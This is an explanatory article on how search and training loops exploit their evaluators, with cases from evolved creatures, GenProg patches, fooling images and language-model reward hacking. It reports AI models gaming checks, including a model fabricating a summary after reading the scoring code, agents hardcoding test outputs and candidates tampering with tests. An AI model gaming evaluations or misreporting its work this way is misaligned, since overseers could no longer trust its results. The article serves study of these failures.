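# How search exploits its evaluator when a language model both proposes and judges the candidates

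## The search loop and the ways its score can be satisfied wrongly

A search program produces many possible solutions to a problem, scores each one and builds on those that score best. The method suits problems whose answers are easier to test than to invent, and engineers have applied it for decades to schedules, circuits and software. Large language models now often produce the solutions, and in some systems a language model also scores them. Every such search can go wrong in the same way, because it keeps any solution that scores well, even one that doesn't serve the purpose the score was written for.

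A candidate is a proposed solution, whether a program, a text, an answer or a proof. The generator is the part of the search that proposes candidates, and the evaluator is whatever scores them.

### One loop in four forms

The generator proposes candidates, the evaluator scores them, and a selection rule keeps the best. The generator then varies those, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

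Evolutionary search follows this order most literally, using a whole population of candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs, as having two components. A language model mutates some of the better programs in the population, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, acts as the fitness function (the scoring rule of an evolutionary search). *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes one cycle in detail. The system picks a parent program from a database according to its score, puts the parent's code into a prompt, gets an edit from the language model, runs the edited program to score it, and stores the program and its score for the next round. A run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

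Best-of-N selection runs the search loop only once. The generator draws N candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest scorer without varying any of them. This is simpler than evolutionary search, but *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens.

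Iterative revision works on a single candidate. A model drafts an essay, receives a score and perhaps comments, rewrites the draft, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. A model can also revise instructions for another model, or a software agent's tools and code, in the same way.

Training on a score changes the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and updating the model's parameters makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

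*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) puts selection, prompt revision and training into one formal setup. They differ mainly in which behaviours they can produce and whether the effects last. Best-of-N selection can only return something the generator already produces occasionally, and it doesn't affect later answers. A revised prompt carries its changes, good or bad, into every later use. Training can make a behaviour that almost never occurred a regular one.

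### Exploitation, honest failure and luck

Specification exploitation means scoring well under the stated rule while failing its purpose. Much of the literature calls it specification gaming or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a well-known example. Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

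*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly but is not what the model's developers or users intended. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model has to complete a batch of written tasks, but one task file is empty and the scoring code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. All the frontier models in the study exploited their instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with further reinforcement learning did so between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor, which is some evidence that training on a score gives a model a lasting tendency to do this.

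Both parts of the test are necessary because a high score reached by an unexpected route may be what the designers hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which AlphaGo played to the astonishment of Go experts, and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. The distinction has to be made by someone who knows what the rule was for. Exploitation also doesn't require any intent to cheat. Wahi points out that repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring outputs can be enough.

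An honest failure is a candidate that addresses the real task and gets it wrong. To separate honest failures from hacks, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems with test files they could read and edit. On 145 clearly specified problems, OpenAI's Codex failed honestly 21.4% of the time and hardcoded answers, writing the expected test outputs into its code, 0.7% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Code failed honestly on 35.2% and hardcoded answers on 2.1%. On another 20.7% it submitted heuristics, such as code that works through small inputs but returns a fixed guess for large ones. *EvilGenie* describes these as undesirable but does not call them outright hacks. The distinction is not always clear, since in three cases a heuristic passed even the tests that the agent had never seen. Codex hardcoded answers more often when the tests were flawed,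 doing so on four of nine further problems whose tests rejected valid answers or violated the problem's own terms.

Luck can also produce a score that is too high. If a search measures several candidates with some random error and keeps the top one, it tends to pick a candidate whose error was favourable. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the best-scoring version. When the loop scored each version on 16 test items, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the overstatement fell to between 1 and 5 points. More data is therefore a good remedy for luck, but it does nothing against a candidate that exploits the scoring rule itself, because such a candidate earns the same undeserved score on every new item. Exposing it requires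 a hidden check, a test of true quality that neither the search nor its evaluator has access to.

Goodhart's law, named for a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes a "regressional" form, in which the score and the goal are only imperfectly correlated, from an "extremal" form, in which heavy optimisation reaches unusual candidates for which the correlation no longer exists.

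### Four faults

Suppose a school wants a program to draw up its exam timetable, and it scores each candidate program by counting the pupils who would have to sit two exams at once.

The rule may omit part of the purpose. The count sets no end date, so a timetable with one exam a month has no clashes, even though it finishes after the pupils have left. Real rules have equally obvious gaps. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a language model had to balance the workload among a large model's "experts", the sub-networks that divide its computation. It reached a high balance score by giving 97% of them zero weight.

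The scoring code may have a bug. For example, it might compare start times as text and treat "9:00" and "09:00" as different times, so a program that alternates between the two spellings would hide half its clashes. Simulators have similar bugs, which evolved virtual creatures revealed long before language models existed. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

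The evaluator may misjudge what it is shown. Suppose the school stops counting clashes and asks a language model to rate each timetable instead. One candidate opens with a note that a full check found no clashes, and the model gives it top marks without checking the timetable itself. Human evaluators can be misled too. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, and the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object.

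Finally, the candidate may alter the measurement. Suppose the timetable program runs on the same computer as the scoring code and deletes the enrolments of every pupil with a clash. The scoring code then counts correctly from false data. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of AlphaEvolve, describes a milder case in which a mathematician came across a candidate program that had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

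Each fault needs a different fix. An incomplete rule needs another clause, a bug needs debugging, and an evaluator that accepts bad candidates too easily may need replacing. Keeping the evaluator and its data where no candidate can reach them helps prevent tampering.

### What evaluators read and return

A coded evaluator is fixed code, such as a test suite or a numerical check, that reads the candidate's output or executes the candidate and returns a number or a pass. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on the AlphaEvolve pipeline, requires someone to "manually design an unhackable evaluator" that turns each solution into a single number. That is a fair ideal, but whoever writes the code has to work out how to meet it. Such checks are also narrow, since a program that looks only at the final answer gives a correct guess the same mark as sound reasoning.

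A trained classifier learns to score from labelled examples. It takes raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a confidence for each label. Reward models, which are common in chatbot training, work similarly. They take a prompt and a response and return one number that predicts how much people would prefer that response. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that learned scores are weak where training examples were sparse. Strong optimisation pushes candidates into those regions, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

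A judge is a language model used as an evaluator. It reads the candidate and written instructions, sometimes with a reference answer (a known correct solution), and returns a grade, verdict or ranking, often with reasons. *JET* (2026) develops a judge on tasks whose true rewards are known, then freezes it and uses it to supply scores and diagnoses while agent programs evolve on new tasks. A judge can assess things for which nobody has written a test, but the candidate's wording affects its judgment. Wahi reports a prompt-revision system in which one edit raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit adopted vocabulary that the judge was more likely to pass, but did not change the system's precision at identifying actual defects.

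### Why a long search finds a rare exploit

An evaluator can be right nearly always and still be unsafe to search against. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, that every exploit outscores every honest candidate, and that the generator draws candidates independently. The chance that a search of N candidates contains at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^N.

The chance of sampling at least one exploit is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000, and 99.995% for 10,000. Because the exploit outscores everything else, these are also the chances that best-of-N selection returns an exploit. Searches of 10,000 or more candidates are ordinary. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, an AlphaEvolve run can generate many tens of thousands of programs. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because a check of the evaluator on 200 random candidates would find no exploit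 about 82% of the time.

A longer search also finds genuinely better candidates, so quality often rises before it falls. Wahi gives an exact example with five possible outputs. The evaluator gives its highest score to the output it misjudges most, which has a true quality of only 0.10 and a 0.5% chance of appearing in each draw. A single draw has an average true quality of 0.31. Best-of-N raises this average to a peak of 0.68 at eight draws, but with more draws it falls towards 0.10 because the bad output is increasingly likely to appear and be selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Whether quality declines depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed across candidates. Adding ten points to every candidate's score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

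In evolutionary search, an exploit's high score makes it likely to be chosen as a parent, and its offspring start from code that already contains the trick. In the experiments of Ishibashi and colleagues, 70% of parent selections came from the top 20% of programs by score. If a single exploit received all of those selections and only half of its offspring kept the trick, exploits would make up 35% of new candidates, up from one in a thousand. The system also divided its population into five "islands" that evolved separately, and periodically copied each island's best programs to its neighbours, so a successful exploit could spread between islands.

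The task in those experiments was to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best valid packings scored about 2.636. When a stronger model generated the candidates and nothing screened them, the highest recorded scores passed 10 billion. When a second language model screened the candidates, it flagged about 8% to 17% of the stronger model's programs as exploits and none of the weaker model's. These rates are rough because they come from two runs per condition and depend on the screening model's judgment. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a dominant exploit can make the rest of a search meaningless, but here the unscreened runs still contained a valid packing as good as any from the screened runs. That packing was easy to find because no arrangement of 26 circles in the square can reach a score of 3, so the researchers could discard every score above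 that.

Essays and informal proofs have no such ceiling. Their evaluator is often a judge, whose score depends partly on the candidate's wording. A coded evaluator may have bugs, and a candidate may tamper with it, but no phrasing will persuade it. If the same model writes and judges the candidates, it may make the same errors in both roles, since a false step that seemed plausible enough to write may seem plausible again during grading.

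## Evolved creatures and program repairs that satisfied hand-written tests

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures mostly treated specification exploitation as a nuisance, fixed the bug and passed the story on by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected these stories first-hand in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, chose the best of 90 submissions and made the contributors co-authors. The collection had 27 anecdotes at first, according to a blog summary of the same title, and a later version has 32. The journal *Artificial Life* published the paper in 2020.

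The anecdotes fall into four categories. In "misspecified fitness functions", the scoring rule differs from what the experimenter intended. In "unintended debugging", candidates exploit a software or hardware bug that nobody knew about. The other two categories involve no exploitation. One covers legitimate solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, including evolved images that a museum hung, and the other covers results that resemble something in nature.

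Lehman and colleagues selected their anecdotes for being surprising, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred, so the anecdotes show that surprises can happen in digital evolution but not how often. They take the number and variety of the anecdotes as a sign that surprise is common, and they suggest surveying practitioners to find out.

### Bodies that met a movement score

Sims (1994), in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, bred simulated animals made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. For movement on land, the fitness function was a creature's average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or a snake-like crawl, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Falling converted a tall body's potential energy into speed, and some creatures added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this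 by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump, and had to correct the score twice. At first, the score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced what Krcah wanted, creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally the winner was a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was already high.

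Krcah then measured the lowest block instead. The new score was the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a tower standing still would earn nothing. Some of the creatures that evolved under this rule were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times higher than before. When Krcah watched them move, he saw long, thin poles with a few heavy blocks on top. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Turning upside down lifts a creature's foot by roughly the creature's length, so the corrected rule still rewarded tall bodies.

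### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. An organism that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations instead, so he needed to stop replication rates from improving.

Ofria therefore built a filter. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured its replication rate. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant went back into the population. Replication rates should have stayed flat, and they did for a while, but later they began to climb.

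This happened because the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but replicated quickly everywhere else. The filter deleted every fast mutant except those that behaved differently in the test.

Ofria first drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment, so the organisms could no longer recognise the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it could use the task in the main environment, and its exact copies faced no further test because the system tested organisms only when they mutated. The correction that finally worked replaced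 the separate test with tracking of replication rates along each line of descent in the main population. The system removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, so an organism could no longer escape removal by replicating slowly in a separate test.

### A landing that broke the simulator

Unlike the evaluators in the cases so far, the one in Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment had an error in its arithmetic. Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A good score required low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

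Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious of that speed, Feldt checked the evolutionary algorithm, found no bug, and turned to the physics simulator. In the simulator, a force too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. The evolved controllers braked so violently that the simulator sometimes recorded no force, and therefore no stress, so a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft got a perfect score.

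Sims warned in 1994 that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". His swimming creatures exploited one by twitching small body parts very fast. The simulator approximated motion in short steps, and at high speeds its errors accumulated, adding energy that pushed the creatures through the water.

A suspicious score can still be correct, however. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a fault in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible input. It passed every test because it used the order in which the system evaluated its rules. They could confirm this only because the problem was small enough to test every input.

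### How GenProg evolves a patch

Unlike these stories, research on automatic program repair provides a count of such cases. Automatic program repair aims to fix bugs without a programmer. The user supplies the faulty program and a test suite, and the system searches for a patch, a small change to the code that makes the program pass every test. GenProg is the best-known early system, and *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes how it works.

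The test suite includes at least one negative test, which the program currently fails because of the bug, and positive tests, which it currently passes and which represent the behavior a repair must preserve. GenProg creates a population of altered programs, 40 of them in the 2012 experiments. Its random mutations delete a whole statement, insert a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or swap two statements, so it never writes a new statement. Later systems use a language model to make the changes. GenProg concentrates its mutations on code that runs during the negative test, especially code that no positive test reaches. It also combines parts of two parent programs into offspring.

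Each altered program gets the score

fitness = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed),

or zero if it does not compile. Suppose there are five positive tests and one negative test. The original program scores 5 and a full repair scores 15. A program that passes the negative test and breaks all five of the others scores 10, twice as much as the original. GenProg would not accept that program as a repair, but would favour it as a parent. The search stops when some program passes everything, and GenProg then strips out each change that makes no difference to any test.

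In this procedure, only the tests specify what the program is for. In the 2013 keynote *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, listed the consequences. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no items out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input, which sorting also requires.

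In another experiment, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. Lehman and colleagues report that a manual inspection found that one program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare against. The deletion also gave perfect scores to the other programs in the population, including those that hadn't deleted anything themselves. In a third case, the fitness function limited processor time to stop endless loops, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

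### The 2015 reanalysis

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in a benchmark of large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked those patches and others from two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random instead of evolving patches, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

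They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the correct output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect. To test plausibility, they applied each patch, recompiled the program and checked its output on each test input. They then studied every plausible patch in its context, and for each one they judged incorrect, they produced a test case that it failed.

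| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only delete functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column counts patches equivalent to removing one statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit statement that skips the code after it. These make up 95% of GenProg's plausible patches. Of the 55 defects GenProg reportedly repaired, only 18 have a plausible patch and only 2 have a correct one.

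These figures combine two different failures. The first is that 304 of GenProg's patches did not pass the tests in their intended form. The acceptance checks used what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies, which look for some sign of success without examining the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and 137 of the 155 accepted patches gave wrong outputs.

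The test script for PHP, a programming language, is itself written in PHP. GenProg ran that script on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could alter the program that was testing it. GenProg also discarded the half of the script's exit status that records a crash, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as passing. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible. Weimer had described the same confusion over exit codes two years earlier, as a lesson in how hard it is to connect a repair tool to a real project's tests.

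The second failure is overfitting to a test suite, in which a patch passes every test used to find it but is still wrong on other inputs. This happened to 105 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches. Typically, the test that exposed the bug was the only one that used a particular feature, so removing the feature was enough to pass the suite. One libtiff defect was a badly written safety check that rejected valid input. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

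To see how weak the tests were, Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. Kali never had to consider more than 1,700 patches for a defect, whereas the earlier systems' search spaces seem to have contained tens of thousands. For many of these defects, deleting something was one of the easiest ways to pass the tests, so finding the exploit did not require a long search.

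Le Goues and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that deleting code isn't necessarily harmful. In their example, a patch to the directory server openldap removed a loop, which limited the server to 127 types of message tag, but openldap defines only about 30. That is a fair defence of that patch, and two of the three correct patches that Kali found also only delete an if statement, as the developers' own fixes did. But it does not justify the benchmark results, because nearly all the deletions there were wrong.

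The percentages come from one set of programs and tests. GenProg's developers chose that benchmark, so the critics could not have picked it to make the system look bad. However, Qi and colleagues expect deletion to succeed less often where tests cover the faulty feature better. They also cite a separate study of 224 defects in Java programs, in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches (19%) were undoubtedly correct, compared with 5 of 110 (about 5%) for GenProg.

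### What each remedy closes

An added test rules out only the candidates that fail it, so other exploits remain, but one test can be enough when the missing requirement is simple. GenProg's first patch for the web server nullhttpd fixed a security hole in the handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data, by removing support for them. None of the five tests included a legitimate POST request. Weimer reports that GenProg produced a high-quality repair once it had a sixth test, and the patch that Le Goues and colleagues published sends the data through existing code that checks its length.

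On the large benchmark, better tests did not lead to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the acceptance checks, added a test to reject each incorrect patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of which passed the tests but were incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One reason is probably that GenProg could not construct a correct patch. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) notes that the correct patches later systems found for these defects lie outside the search spaces of GenProg, RSRepair and AE. If a search space contains no correct solution, any candidate that passes every test is an exploit, and better tests can at most make the search return nothing. That is still better than returning an incorrect patch that someone might install.

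Weimer also proposed checking, before any search begins, whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes would pass the tests. These checks would have caught the empty list and the PHP crashes, but not a patch that deletes one feature and leaves the rest of the program working.

Correcting a fault in a simulator removes one way to get a false high score. Nick Cheney's soft robots evolved bodies of only a few cells because the simulator used coarser time steps for small bodies. A robot could sink into the ground between steps, and the simulator then pushed it out hard enough to move it along. Cheney's team fixed this by raising the minimum body size, changing the time-step calculation and damping contact with the ground. William Punch had less success in a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first results put all the atoms at the same point in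 space. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Human inspection can catch a fault that nobody thought to write a rule against. Marc Schoenauer's team evolved maps of underground rock layers to match the echoes of controlled explosions, and some scored very well on a standard geological criterion. An expert said that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could accept these maps. But inspectors tend to check only what they are asked to check. Before the reanalysis, a study had developers carry out maintenance tasks on code with GenProg patches. The developers were as accurate as with human-written patches and needed less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that the study does not show whether any of them noticed that the patches were wrong.

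Later research on program repair stopped relying on the original tests to show that a patch is correct. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes the two replacements in use. Researchers either label patches by hand, often including those from their own tools, or run them against an independent, automatically generated test suite. This second suite is a hidden check as long as the search never uses it. Once its failures are added to the search as new tests, as in the GenProg reruns, it becomes part of the score and another check is needed.

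All these repairs depended on the evaluator being code that stayed the same and that people could read and run again. Qi and colleagues could identify the line in GenProg's test program that threw away the crash information. They could also rescore 414 patches three years after they were published, because the same patch on the same input gets the same result. Once someone corrects such a line, the correction applies to every later candidate. The evaluator stays fixed only if candidates cannot change it, and they could change it in the cases of the deleted answer files and the patched PHP. A fixed evaluator can also be easier to exploit. Ofria's organisms could evolve a response to the test inputs only because those inputs were the same every time.

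## Images evolved to convince a trained classifier

Nobody can write down a formula for whether a picture shows a starfish, but a neural network can learn to classify such pictures from labelled photographs, and a search can use the network's output as its score. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used such networks as the fitness function of an evolutionary search. They hoped for recognisable pictures, but the search mostly produced what they named fooling images, which the networks classified with near certainty even though people could not recognise them.

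### Confidence as the fitness function

The experiments used two existing classifiers. LeNet classifies handwritten digits and was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale images. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on 1.3 million images from ImageNet. On images outside their training sets, LeNet misclassified 0.94%, and AlexNet's first choice was wrong for 42.6%. For each image, a classifier's confidences across all its classes add up to 100%.

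An image's fitness for a class was the classifier's confidence in that class. The search evolved images for all the classes at once, using an algorithm called MAP-Elites that keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it mutated a random image from this collection and ran the classifier on the result. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image.

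Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stores separate numbers for every pixel, which start as random noise and mutate independently. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels needs 196,608 numbers. The other encoding is a small network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Because it is built from functions such as sine waves and bell curves, it tends to draw stripes, repeated shapes and symmetrical figures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already shown that CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures, by breeding images from the ones they liked.

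### What scored well

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Directly encoded images for every digit reached 99.99% confidence from the digit classifier in fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with directly encoded images, which look like television static, but for 45 of its 1,000 classes the search still produced an image that scored at least 99%. The CPPN images generally scored much higher. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 real photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. The typical CPPN image scored about as high as a correctly classified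 photograph, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

Many CPPN images contained some feature of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. These features often appeared many times. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had raised it. They concluded that the networks had learned the parts of objects better than their overall structure.

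Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, later showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This suggests the images are less meaningless than they look, but a randomly chosen label is easy to reject.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data from a harder version of the task, in which people chose among all 48 labels. Participants agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all suited an image's obvious features. For a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and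 "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, whereas the network's confidence exceeded 99% with all 1,000 labels available. People can see colours and shapes that fit the network's label, but these fit several other labels equally well.

### Why confidence is high where there are no photographs

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that these classifiers can be fooled because they are discriminative models, which estimate p(y|X), the probability of class y given image X. Training on photographs places boundaries between the classes, and those boundaries divide up the whole space of possible images, nearly all of which look nothing like a photograph. The region assigned to "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the part that starfish photographs occupy. An image in that region that is far from any boundary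 can get a very high confidence even if it is also far from every photograph.

Bayes' rule shows what the confidence leaves out:

p(y|X) = p(X|y) p(y) / p(X),

where p(X) is the probability of meeting the image at all, and equals the sum of p(X|k) p(k) over every class k. Suppose that for some pattern of orange and blue, p(X|k) p(k) is 10⁻²⁰ for starfish and 10⁻²⁴ for the other 999 classes combined. The pattern is almost impossible as a photograph of anything, yet the probability that it is a starfish comes to 10⁻²⁰ / (10⁻²⁰ + 10⁻²⁴), or 99.99%. Only the ratio between the classes matters. A generative model, which also estimates p(X), could discount its confidence in such an improbable image. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

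The search began with noise or simple patterns and could score well without coming near the photographs. The score rewarded any features that distinguished one class from the rest, and those features amount to much less than a complete object. The same thing happened when Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent instead of evolution. This method computes how the confidence would change with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to raise it. It again reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images.

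This did not show up in the classifiers' published error rates, because those were measured on ordinary images from the same sources as the training data. AlexNet is also harder to repair than a coded evaluator such as GenProg's test program, because its fault lies in its many learned parameters, not in a single line of code.

CPPN images scored poorly, however, for dog and cat breeds, which are heavily represented in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognize these animals better because it had more examples of them. Alternatively, they suggest, an image that resembles a Japanese spaniel may also resemble a Blenheim spaniel, which would take a share of the confidence. Either explanation would imply that larger or more finely divided training sets make fooling harder.

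### Showing the images to a second network

To test whether the images exploited the accidents of one network's training, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting values, evolved CPPN images against one and tested them on the other. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6.1%. On digits, the corresponding figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Labels matched less often between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of AlexNet's. With 1,000 classes, these rates are still far above chance, so some of what the search exploits is common to networks trained on the same photographs.

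A second network thus catches many fooling images, provided that the search has not been optimising against it too. Nguyen and colleagues also tried scoring images by the average confidence of three networks (AlexNet, a close variant of it and GoogLeNet). After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, compared with 88.11% for AlexNet alone, though the AlexNet search ran for 1,000 generations more. Averaging probably made fooling images harder to find, but the search still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, which requires at least 70% from each network.

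### Retraining on the fooling images

Another remedy is to train the evaluator on its own failures, which researchers have since also tried with language-model judges. Nguyen and colleagues collected CPPN images evolved against a classifier, put them in a new "fooling images" class and trained a new classifier on the enlarged set. Then they ran evolution again.

With digits, retraining on fooling images failed. The first round added 6,000 fooling images to the training set and each later round added 1,000, until they made up about a quarter of the fifteenth network's training set. The median confidence that evolution reached dipped to 72.5% against the fourth network and 76.1% against the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% against the fifteenth.

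With ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new network was as accurate on ordinary photographs as the old one. The result depended on giving the fooling class 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

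They then tested the retrained ImageNet network on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, which people had bred from CPPNs. It assigned 45 of them (64%) to the fooling class, although it had not been trained on CPPN pictures like these. It had learned to identify the style of CPPN images, whether or not they depict anything. This helps protect against a search that uses the same generator, but the network also rejects many of the recognisable pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had originally hoped to evolve. The test also doesn't show how the network would perform against a generator with another style.

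### Recognisable images from the same search

Some of the evolved images did resemble their class, including a chain-link fence, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly. In companion work, the same three researchers treated this as the beginning of an "Innovation Engine", a search that uses a neural network to find and collect new and interesting things of many kinds. Their first version again evolved CPPN images to maximise an ImageNet classifier's confidence. They entered a selection of images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. Their entry won an award. Lehman and colleagues report in their collection of anecdotes that it hung in the university's art museum and that visitors didn't know it was evolved.

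The award is good evidence that the search could produce images worth looking at. It is weaker evidence about the score, because people chose which images to submit and a jury can admire a picture without recognising its subject.

Lehman, Risi and Clune tested recognisability more directly in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. They evolved three-dimensional objects, rendered each from six angles and multiplied the classifier's six confidences together, so an object had to score well from every angle. They asked 23 people to rank three images by their resemblance to a named class. The first showed an object the classifier had classified with high confidence, the second an object with moderate confidence, and the third an object evolved for a different class. The group as a whole did not rank the third image first on any of the 20 questions. The classifier's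 confidence evidently tracks something people see too, at least for the classes in which evolution had succeeded and when the wrong answer is an arbitrary object.

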